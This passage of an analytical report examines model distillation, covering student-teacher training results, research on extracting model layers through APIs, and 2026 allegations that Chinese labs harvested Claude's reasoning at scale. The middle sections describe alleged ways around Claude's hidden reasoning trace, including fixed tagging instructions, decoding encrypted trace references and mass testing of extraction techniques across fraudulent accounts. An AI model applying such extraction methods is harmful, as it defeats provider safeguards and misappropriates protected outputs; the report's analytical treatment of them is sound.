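The largest of these students kept about nine tenths of the teacher's AIME score with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest kept about a third, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Size limits how much a student can learn from the teacher. Even so, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1*, the distilled students did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning.

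The table covers only subjects that the teacher's examples were meant to improve. Ettinger and colleagues ran the 32-billion-parameter student through a wider set of tests, along with Qwen's own assistant model of the same size and generation. The student scored far higher on the 2024 AIME, with 70.3 percent against 15.7, and slightly lower on PopQA, a test of factual recall, with 26.7 against 28.0. On AlpacaEval, which rates ordinary chat replies, it scored only 26.2 against 81.9. The students of 2023 had learned to chat like their teacher without gaining its ability, whereas this one did well at competition math but poorly at chat.

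DeepSeek also trained R1's students under easier conditions than someone copying a closed model would have. It owned R1, could read the model's full reasoning, and could generate as much of that reasoning as it wanted.

### The best teacher and the limits of imitation

Guha and colleagues in OpenThoughts, a collaboration of university and company researchers, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to learn which data produces a good student model. In each one they changed a single step in preparing the data, generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them.

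The choice of questions mattered a great deal, with a 17-point difference between the best and worst sources of coding questions. Asking the teacher the same question 16 times was a good way to enlarge the data set, since the answers varied. Removing answers that seemed wrong brought no significant benefit.

Their most surprising result was that a weaker model made a better teacher. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Yet students trained on QwQ's answers did better, by an average of 1.9 points when the questions were about code and 2.6 when they were about mathematics. A third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, was much worse than either. The experiments don't show why QwQ was the best teacher, but its reasoning may be easier for a small model to imitate.

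Lambert reports that developers of open reasoning data have found it very hard to improve their recipes by switching to stronger teachers. If that holds more widely, copyists may learn just as well from a provider's older models when it withholds only the newest, or may not need a closed model at all, since QwQ and R1 are open-weight. But Guha and colleagues compared three open models as teachers for one small student, and their result may not extend to a large student learning from Claude or GPT.

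The researchers then scaled up their best recipe to 1.2 million examples and used them to train OpenThinker3-7B. It scored 53 percent on the 2025 AIME and beat DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests. Part of that lead may come from how the researchers ran the tests. On GPQA, OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.7 percent, and they measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2 percent. Epoch AI's table lists the student at 49.1 percent, which would reduce the lead on that test from 20.5 points to 4.6.

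The Allen Institute for AI published scores for every stage of Olmo 3's training, which show what happened after the model learned by imitation. The developers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 2.25 million examples, with most of the reasoning traces coming from QwQ and R1. After this supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model scored 66.2 percent on the 2025 AIME. More SFT on traces from the newer Qwen3-32B made it worse. Ettinger and colleagues took this as a sign that they were "approaching saturation on learning from imitation", though a much stronger teacher might have given a different result.

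They also paired each of the same Qwen3-32B answers with a worse one from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and trained Olmo to prefer the better answer. This raised Olmo's AIME score to 70.7 percent, although training it to imitate the better answers directly had made it worse. The difference between the two answers apparently provided a useful training signal that the better answer alone did not.

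Reinforcement learning then took the score to 72.5 percent, and to 78.1 when the developers extended it from 750 to 2,300 steps. It had a larger effect on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where the model scored 37.0 percent after SFT, 34.4 after preference training and 68.1 after the longer reinforcement learning. The model therefore had most of its final AIME score after imitation, but gained almost half of its final IFBench score through reinforcement learning.

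### Why the later students did better

The student models of 2025 started from better base models. Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-2 and the first LLaMA models, and they predicted that imitation would work well once the base model was strong. Qwen's later models had learned far more mathematics and code before they were trained on any teacher's outputs. Training a base model remains expensive. Olmo 3 took about 56 days to train on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and roughly 47 of those days went into the base model.

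The training data had also changed. The 2023 collection consisted mostly of ordinary chats, with final answers and no reasoning traces. The later sets focused on mathematics, code and science and included every step of the reasoning. They were also much larger. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, more than 25 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used.

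These changes happened together, so the studies cannot show exactly how much each contributed. OpenThoughts comes closest to isolating the effect of data, because it used the same base model with four generations of data. The model's 2024 AIME score rose from 14.3 percent with the first dataset to 69.0 percent with the last, so more and better data alone can greatly improve results once the base model is good enough.

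The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to. In both 2023 and 2025, a student model improved on a narrow skill when its training data covered that skill. Factual recall improved little in either year, except where the training questions closely resembled the test. By 2025, however, researchers had found that examples can teach step-by-step reasoning, a skill that is useful for many kinds of problem.

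### Copying behaviour and recovering parameters

Each of these students has its own weights, which can be entirely different from its teacher's, even though the two may solve the same problems. The student's developer has learned nothing about the teacher's weights. Recovering those weights through an API is a separate problem, and researchers have made far less progress on it.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues were the first to extract exact information of this kind from commercial language models, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A model's last layer converts its internal state, a list of a few thousand numbers, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the scores all come from that much shorter list, they follow a pattern that reveals the list's length and, with enough queries, the layer itself. For under $20, the researchers recovered the last layer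 of OpenAI's small models ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation that they couldn't determine. For the larger GPT-3.5-Turbo, they recovered only the length of the list, and estimated that recovering the layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

The last layer is a small part of a model, and nobody could run a model from it alone. In the open model LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million parameters, or roughly 2 percent of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, it is about 0.4 percent. The attack also relied on features that let customers see or adjust token scores, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them.

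*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works out what an outsider can learn when an API shows only the scores of the most likely tokens. In the soup example, suppose the API gives the relative scores of "hot" and "cold", 0.7 to 0.2, and hides the rest. "Salty" cannot score higher than "cold", so its unscaled score lies between 0 and 0.2, and its probability lies between 0 and 0.2/1.1, or 18 percent. Nie and colleagues proved that this upper limit is also the greatest possible distance between two teachers that both fit what the outsider has seen.

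A real vocabulary has so many hidden tokens that the uncertainty becomes very large. In measurements on a small Qwen model with 151,936 tokens, the limit averaged 91 percent when the 20 highest scores were visible. If the API gives actual probabilities instead of relative scores, the outsider at least knows how much probability is missing, which was 17.6 percent on average, but not how the model divides it among the remaining tokens.

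But a student model can acquire a teacher model's skills without the teacher's exact probabilities. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0 to 44.6 percent, and then tried to transfer the improvement to students. Students recovered 12 percent of the improvement from the teacher's top scores alone, 56 percent from the full set of scores, and 96 percent from the teacher's written solutions without any scores.

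This result differs from the soup example, where the full distribution was more useful than a sampled word, because the students saw different text. The scores covered only a fixed set of prompts, while the written solutions showed the working from beginning to end. The test also favoured the copyist, because teacher and student started as the same 0.6-billion-parameter model and differed in a single skill. Still, R1's students, which were much larger than this one and came from different model families than their teacher, also learned from text alone.

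## What companies and governments allege, and what has been shown

A developer with a good base model can improve it a lot by training it on another model's text. American companies and the US government accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale with Claude, GPT and Gemini. To prove it, an accuser has to connect many requests to a particular company and then show that the company trained a model on the answers. Providers can see the requests on their own servers, but they can't see the training, which happens on someone else's. Showing how much the finished model gained is even harder.

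### OpenAI and Google

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models. DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI had investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Rumours had been circulating since December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, the model behind R1. OpenAI declined to give Fortune (2025) any details of its evidence. The bans were based on suspicion and don't establish what the account holders did with the models' answers.

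Outsiders had to reason from motive. *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), a paper from NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, concludes that DeepSeek likely distilled a model such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because the methods were widely available and paying people to judge answers to realistic prompts, the alternative, is expensive. The same reasoning would apply to almost any developer with a limited budget.

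OpenAI repeated its accusation in a memo to Congress on 12 February 2026. The same month, Google described a campaign of about 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. That is an eighth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train smaller models from R1, but more than three times the number the OpenThoughts researchers used in each experiment, so it could be enough to teach a small model a narrow skill. The number of queries doesn't show whether anyone trained a model on the answers.

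### Anthropic's first report

Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accusing three Chinese developers of running over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 700 per account, which a programmer with a coding agent could easily reach, so a single account may not have looked unusual.

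Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and described the kinds of evidence behind them. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised requests and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced their metadata to specific researchers at the company. The metadata in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

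These details are specific, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic did not publish the records. Anthropic said industry partners had seen the same activity on their own platforms "in some cases", but did not name the partners or the cases.

The prompts are the best evidence of purpose. Some of DeepSeek's alleged requests gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have produced it, which is odd for an ordinary customer to want but a good way to make training data. Others asked for politically acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

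DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers against a rubric to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. Lambert had doubted that Chinese laboratories use the strongest closed models as graders, because of the cost. He could still be right about large-scale grading, since DeepSeek's alleged traffic totaled about 150,000 exchanges.

Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly concentrated on coding and tool use, which many lawful customers also want from Claude. Anthropic infers their purpose more from repetition than from the subject of the prompts. It described tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, sent through hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow ability.

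### Alibaba and the September report

The US government took up the accusation on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of copying American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

According to Anthropic, a much larger campaign had begun the day before. In a June letter, the company accused operators "affiliated with Alibaba and Alibaba Qwen" of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported these figures. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against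 Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

Anthropic published a broader report on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of further campaigns since February. The daily averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the length of each period, assuming the May to July campaigns ran for the full three months.

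| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Daily average | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Extracted reasoning; passed its customers' requests to Claude |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Extracted reasoning; passed its customers' requests to Claude |
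| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Extracted Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Not given | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given | Ran a reseller through a shell company to collect exchanges |

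The totals cover different periods, so comparing them directly can be misleading. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. DeepSeek's total is also about 80 times the one Anthropic attributed to it in February. DeepSeek may have used Claude much more, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting that use.

The two figures for Alibaba cover some of the same weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If the June letter included all of Alibaba's traffic up to 5 June, at least 122 million exchanges must have followed in the next eight weeks, an average of about 2.2 million a day. That is compatible with Anthropic's reported peak of nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic does not explain the difference between the two figures, and it may also have found earlier traffic that it missed in June.

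### How the companies allegedly got the reasoning

Claude's API hides the raw reasoning trace, and Anthropic describes several ways around this. Alibaba allegedly added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering, and then turned the transcripts into examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the encrypted reference to the trace that comes with each answer, opened a new session and induced Claude to convert the reference back into readable text. Anthropic also says that a laboratory it doesn't name sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different extraction technique. Most of the techniques failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. If Anthropic is right, hiding the trace made it harder to collect but didn't prevent collection.

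Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly used Claude to answer some of their own customers, so those answers would not show how capable Kimi or DeepSeek's models are. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly looked for customers who were using its models inside coding tools such as Claude Code, and forwarded the requests of some of them to Claude Opus.

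*Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, treats all 23 million Moonshot exchanges and 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges as forwarded customer questions. Anthropic reports those numbers as distillation totals. The only count it gives for forwarded requests is about 300,000, for Moonshot.

Outsiders could have tested this allegation while the forwarding was going on. Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprint test to catch resellers substituting one model for another, and the same test could also detect Claude answering under Kimi's name. But it would have worked only if the company was forwarding the tester's own requests.

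Xiaomi allegedly saved its customers' conversations and ran them through Claude afterwards to make data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to gather more conversations. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi's customers received Claude's answers.

The allegations against SenseTime and MiniMax concern the resale market. Qian had treated the sale of transfer stations' logs as unverified, but Anthropic now says it happens. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, while MiniMax's shell company sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers from this limited selection, and from MiniMax's concealment of its ownership, that the service existed to collect training data. However, a reseller could offer only those models because its customers want American ones.

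### Gaps in Anthropic's evidence

Shared accounts make each company's requests harder to count. Some of the accounts that Alibaba allegedly used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February, Anthropic had described proxy networks that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. To produce a total for each company, Anthropic had to decide who sent each request, and it doesn't explain how it did so or how often it might be wrong.

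Metadata that identifies an Alibaba engineer doesn't show whether Claude's answer went into a training set, because employees have other reasons to use Claude, such as writing code. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude for its own research, including work on model architecture. A fixed instruction to write out the reasoning is much better evidence that the answer was used for training.

Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic cannot see inside Alibaba's data centres, but it may have learned about the training from requests sent to Claude. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's staff used Claude to help build their training infrastructure, and SenseTime's staff used it to write a distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. Anthropic doesn't say whether its claim about the finished Qwen models is based on such requests, and it published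 no comparison of Qwen models trained with and without the transcripts.

It says that in its own research, distillation produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Without the experiment's details, outsiders can't tell whether the student model resembled Qwen or how much it improved.

Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February report it used the campaigns to argue for American export controls on advanced chips. This makes an independent check of its records more important, though it is no reason to assume the figures are invented.

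### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's longer report, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory for American developers. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

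Five of these companies also appear in Anthropic's report. The agencies add StepFun and leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap doesn't necessarily corroborate Anthropic's claims, because Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. The agencies may have independent evidence, but in their attributions they don't distinguish it from information that companies gave them.

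The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "core" of the accused companies' development strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of queries measures only how much a company took. Judging whether distillation was the core of its work also requires knowing how much the company did itself, including its pre-training and its own reinforcement learning. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they don't estimate that cost.

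A more basic problem with the agencies' list of sources for DeepSeek is the dates. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled data from 12 American models to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), and V3 a month earlier. At least eight of the 12 models came out after R1. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and at the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

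The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, late enough to use Claude 3.7 but too early for GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5. It could have used those two models for V3.2, which it released in December 2025. In that case, "V3" would mean the whole series, and the distillation would have continued for months after mid-2025. That still wouldn't explain how GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 helped train R1, which the agencies describe as released in early 2025. They may have combined evidence about several DeepSeek models under the names V3 and R1.

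Other entries in the list are also puzzling. One is "GPT-4 Nano", which probably means GPT-4.1 nano. Moonshot's sources include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so Moonshot could have run it without an account. MiniMax's sources include Claude Code, which is a coding tool rather than a model.

The agencies labelled the document version 1.0, and no correction has come to light. DeepSeek may well have queried every model on the list, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 cannot have contributed to the original R1. The error also makes the lists for other companies harder to trust, and readers have less public information to check those against. Those lists include the disputed claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's account of Moonshot mentions Opus but not Fable.

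Help Net Security reports the allegation that Z.ai distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning. Anthropic's report partly matches this. Anthropic says that over ten days in June, Zhipu, as Z.ai is known in China, collected reasoning from Opus 4.8 through 273 accounts, and that 770,609 exchanges passed through the system that cleaned the traces. Anthropic does not name GPT-5.5 in that account.

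### What Chinese researchers published themselves

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own papers. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, says the use of US models to train Chinese ones has spread from academic experiments to industry.

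In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could make developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then using the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

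In these papers, the people who did the training report which model they used as a teacher and what they trained on its answers, which the providers can't establish from their logs. But the papers describe ordinary research projects with GPT-4o and o1, and collecting 5,000 answers doesn't require thousands of false accounts. They don't show that Alibaba trained its strongest models on hidden reasoning from Claude. A company would also be unlikely to publish a description of a secret campaign, so the absence of one from Reuters' documents is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

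Reuters found that Chinese policy encourages distillation in general, particularly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. A national policy package from January 2026 supports distillation for industrial uses. The government documents did not instruct companies to distill American models.

### Looking for a teacher in the finished model

Outsiders who can't see the logs or the training data can still examine the finished model. The simplest test is to ask the model who made it, since a student may repeat its teacher's name. Researchers can also compare its writing style with that of suspected teachers. This might work because students pick up their teacher's habits. The student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained, for example, picked up ChatGPT's use of lists and its confident tone.

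But those student models were trained mostly on conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. A developer who collects web text for pre-training may pick up the same conversations, or the Claude reasoning that circulates on Hugging Face, without ever querying OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. A resemblance to ChatGPT or Claude may show that the training data included their output, but not who collected it or whether the developer used it deliberately.

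A model that doesn't resemble a closed model may still have been trained with its help. Olmo 3's developers removed training examples that name other companies, and a developer trying to hide its use of a closed model could do the same. It could also use the closed model only to grade answers and select questions.

The University of Virginia researchers suggested a more controlled test: distilling various teachers into newly pre-trained models and measuring whether the students become strong general models. Such an experiment could show that distillation can produce a model like DeepSeek's, but not that DeepSeek made its model this way, because another method might lead to the same scores.

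### The Chinese replies

The day after the joint advisory was issued, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called its allegations groundless and without legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard.

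The charge of a double standard has some basis. Olmo 3's American developers trained it on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, but they disclosed this, and both models are open-weight. Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its models is closer to the conduct at issue. Musk made the admission under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI cited it, according to Engadget. Neither example involves an American company secretly querying a closed Chinese model on a mass scale, and the ministry's statement did not name such a case.

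Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang in June that Anthropic's complaint against Alibaba was an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese competitors. He spoke about three months before Anthropic also accused SenseTime. His argument concerns Anthropic's motives and whether distillation is legitimate in general, not the accounts and exchanges in the June letter.

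Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told US Commerce Department officials that distillation is a standard technique but that they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. One person familiar with the discussions also told Reuters that Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. Developers could have asked this because they want to follow the rules or fear sanctions, so the request is not an admission.

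The evidence is strongest for the requests themselves and becomes weaker with each step towards a finished model:

| Claim | Status | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of false accounts sent requests to American models | Documented by the providers | Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges; OpenAI's and Microsoft's bans | Records that outsiders can check |
| Chinese researchers trained models on OpenAI's outputs | Documented in their own papers | The papers that Reuters reviewed | A link to the secret campaigns or to the strongest Chinese models |
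| Particular companies sent the requests | Inferred | Metadata, payments, infrastructure and timing | An explanation of how Anthropic divided traffic from shared accounts |
| The senders wanted training data | Inferred, most convincingly where prompts extracted reasoning | The wording and repetition of the prompts | The training sets |
| Particular models, such as Qwen 3.7 or R1, learned from the answers | Alleged | Statements by Anthropic and the three agencies | Training records and, for R1, a possible set of dates |
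| The answers made a finished model much better | Not shown | Anthropic's unpublished research on distillation in general | A comparison of the same model trained with and without the answers |

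## How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation

Even if every exchange Anthropic counted was used for training, the count wouldn't measure how much the resulting models gained. That would require knowing how much weaker Qwen or Kimi would be today, or how many months later they would have reached the same level, if their developers had never trained on a closed model's outputs.

Without access to API-only models, the developers could have paid experts to write examples, trained on the outputs of an open-weight model or used more of their own computing power. So the effect of distillation is the difference between the model that exists and the best model its developer could have built with those substitutes. Cutting off access tomorrow would have an even smaller effect, because the developers would keep the models and transcripts they already have. People who argue about Chinese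 "dependence" on distillation often switch between these questions without saying so.

### How much text the exchanges contain

Anthropic's February figures for MiniMax and Moonshot come to about 16.4 million exchanges. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Lambert rounded this to 150 to 400 billion tokens, which is 7.5 to 20 times the 20 billion in Olmo 3's SFT set. He thought this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training (everything after pre-training), and that a set ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be reasonable.

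CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for DeepSeek-R1's SFT set and says that the February total, even divided among the three accused companies, exceeds this "by orders of magnitude". Epoch AI's April 2026 essay gives about 4 billion, from 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, but the difference matters little here. An equal three-way split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the larger estimate. But the actual split was very unequal, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than either estimate of R1's set.

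The same assumption gives far larger totals for Anthropic's September counts. The assumption may be too high, because the NSA, CISA and FBI describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which taken literally is closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange. But such loose wording could easily be off by a factor of ten. The table gives the totals for all three values, in billions of tokens.

| Alleged campaign | 1,000 per exchange | 10,000 per exchange | 25,000 per exchange |
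|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, reported in February | 13 | 130 | 325 |
| Moonshot, reported in February | 3.4 | 34 | 85 |
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 | 1,510 | 3,775 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 | 230 | 575 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12 | 121 | 303 |

On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens in three months, or 75 to 189 times Olmo 3's SFT set. The upper end approaches the size of a pre-training corpus. Alibaba may have used Claude's text for pre-training, but it is at least as likely that the average exchange was shorter than Lambert assumed, or that much of the text was never used for training.

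An exchange can be a long coding session or a request to grade one answer, which may return only a number. A coding agent's software usually resends the earlier conversation with every step, so a count that includes inputs counts the same text repeatedly. Lambert also points out that much distillation uses many tokens to clean existing data, which leaves only a few tokens worth training on. Some of the alleged exchanges were failed extraction attempts or ordinary customer questions that the companies passed on to Claude. The number of alleged exchanges could also be too low, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they collected without being detected.

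Even an exact count would be a poor measure of benefit. In OpenThoughts' experiments, the choice of questions and teacher changed the results a great deal even when the number of examples stayed the same. Lambert reports many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse. The volume calculation therefore shows little more than that several of the companies could have collected enough text to matter.

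### The case for a large effect

CNAS infers mainly from the companies' behaviour that distillation helps them. They are technically skilled, compete in a harsh market, and allegedly put a lot of effort into false accounts, proxies and extraction prompts. If this effort weren't helping, CNAS writes, "it would be a remarkable strategic error".

That is a good reason to believe that distillation helps, but it is much weaker evidence of how much it helps, because resold access is cheap. A company that can buy Claude's tokens at a discount of 70 to 90 percent will do so even for a modest improvement, including one it could get elsewhere for slightly more money.

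CNAS also describes how small gains could accumulate. A model that has learned from better examples in SFT can solve more of the problems in RLVR. It then learns from harder problems, and its successful attempts become data for pre-training the next model. Other Chinese developers can train on the result without contacting an American company. Distillation also generates data on American chips, which frees the follower's own chips for other uses.

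Lambert doubts that the effect is large, but he accepts this last point. Some Chinese developers have more money than they can spend on chips, because export controls limit the supply. He says that buying tokens is one of the few ways they can get more computing power, and that getting access to a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It cites an interview in which Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. These statements suggest that people in the industry take distillation seriously, but neither man measured its effect.

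The three agencies make the strongest claim. They assert that the accused companies have significantly shorter development timelines and lower costs, but they don't estimate how many months or dollars distillation saved.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI tried to estimate the size of the gain from distillation in an essay that compares companies by compute, the total amount of calculation they can pay for. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI concluded that distillation probably reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold but not tenfold, which would not be enough to make up for that gap.

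The most direct evidence comes from the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Epoch found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed several-fold when measured by GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and a hundredfold or more when measured by MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch finds the gap between the two results suspicious and warns against generalising from either. Epoch also says in a note that these models learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek fine-tuned them on written examples, which makes the case more relevant to a company that sees only an API's text.

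Epoch also used two cases that cover a broader range of abilities. The first is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe, so Epoch treats the factor of six as an upper limit. The second is OpenAI's "mini" models, which were distilled from its larger ones. Their speed makes it plausible that they have several times fewer parameters, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models do considerably worse on some tests, especially of factual recall. Human preference can also miss differences in capability. In 2023, models trained to imitate ChatGPT impressed crowd workers without becoming more capable.

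One of these cases measures savings in data and another savings in parameters, and Epoch admits that it isn't clear how to convert either into savings in compute. Epoch calls the evidence "patchy" and its own conclusion a weak guess.

If the guess is right, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute that gets a threefold gain from distillation would perform as if it had three tenths, cutting the leader's advantage from a factor of 10 to 3.3. A fivefold gain would cut it to 2. The follower would still be behind, but losing distillation would set it back seriously. A company with plentiful chips would lose much less.

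The leaders also distill. OpenAI's mini models are an example, and Lambert says frontier developers keep some models internal to generate training data. Distillation narrows the gap only to the extent that followers gain more from it than leaders do, and Epoch's cases don't separate that extra gain from the rest.

Epoch sees distillation as a way to catch up, and thinks only original research could take a follower past the leader. Lambert is less sure that distillation limits a follower to the leader's level. He points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus within Anthropic. A follower might in principle surpass another company's model the same way, though he thinks this is unlikely.

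### The case for a small effect

Lambert's main objection, in his August 2026 post, is that most of the improvement needed to match Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has to come after a first round of SFT on another model's reasoning. Developers now get a larger share of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning than they used to, so he thinks distillation is becoming less important.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, made a similar argument in June 2026. He calls synthetic data from frontier models a fantastic way to begin training a model to reason, and says Zyphra also uses model outputs. But he thinks the large gains come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If a model can't yet solve a type of problem, its developer can have it try many times, keep the correct attempts, fine-tune on them and repeat. Millidge considers this somewhat wasteful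 but perfectly workable.

How wasteful it is depends on how often the model succeeds at first. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 1 percent of attempts. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7 percent

so more than nine problems in ten teach it nothing. If a few thousand worked solutions from a teacher raise the success rate to 25 percent, the chance becomes

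1 − 0.75⁸ = 90 percent

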